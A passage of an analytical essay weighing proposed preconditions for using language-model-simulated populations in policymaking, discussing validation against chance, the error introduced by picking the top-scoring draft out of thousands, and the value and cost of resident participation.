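Some researchers want strict preconditions for using simulated societies to make policy, because the outputs are hard to validate and an accurate model of how a population behaves helps people who want to manipulate that population as well as those who want to serve it. They would require developers and officials not to treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical results, and not to simulate any population without its participation or without accountability. They also call for public reports on how developers build each simulation and how officials use it.

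Language models chose better than chance in the message and headline tests, which gives some support to the argument that officials have to decide anyway and an imperfect simulator is better than an unaided guess. But chance is a weak baseline, and none of these tests compared the models with an experienced official or editor. In the Swedish trial, anyone who guessed that money would work best would have beaten all five released models. Britain's probation reform also shows that relying on a confident forecast without a pilot can be expensive.

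The reply is most convincing when an official uses a simulator to compare a few ordinary drafts or to look for objections. It is much weaker when an adviser searches hundreds of drafts for the highest score, because that search selects for error, and an official's guess, however poor, was not produced that way. The reply also doesn't address manipulation.

The preconditions would only partly help with accuracy. Accountability does not improve a simulator's predictions, and a report could describe a simulated population in detail without mentioning that the recommended policy was the best of 3,000. Requiring reports to include that number would add almost no work. Participation could help more, provided that residents judge the winning policy as well as the plan to simulate them, because their answers are evidence that neither the adviser nor the simulator can supply. It is also the most expensive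 condition, and a city would want a simulated population in large part to avoid that expense.
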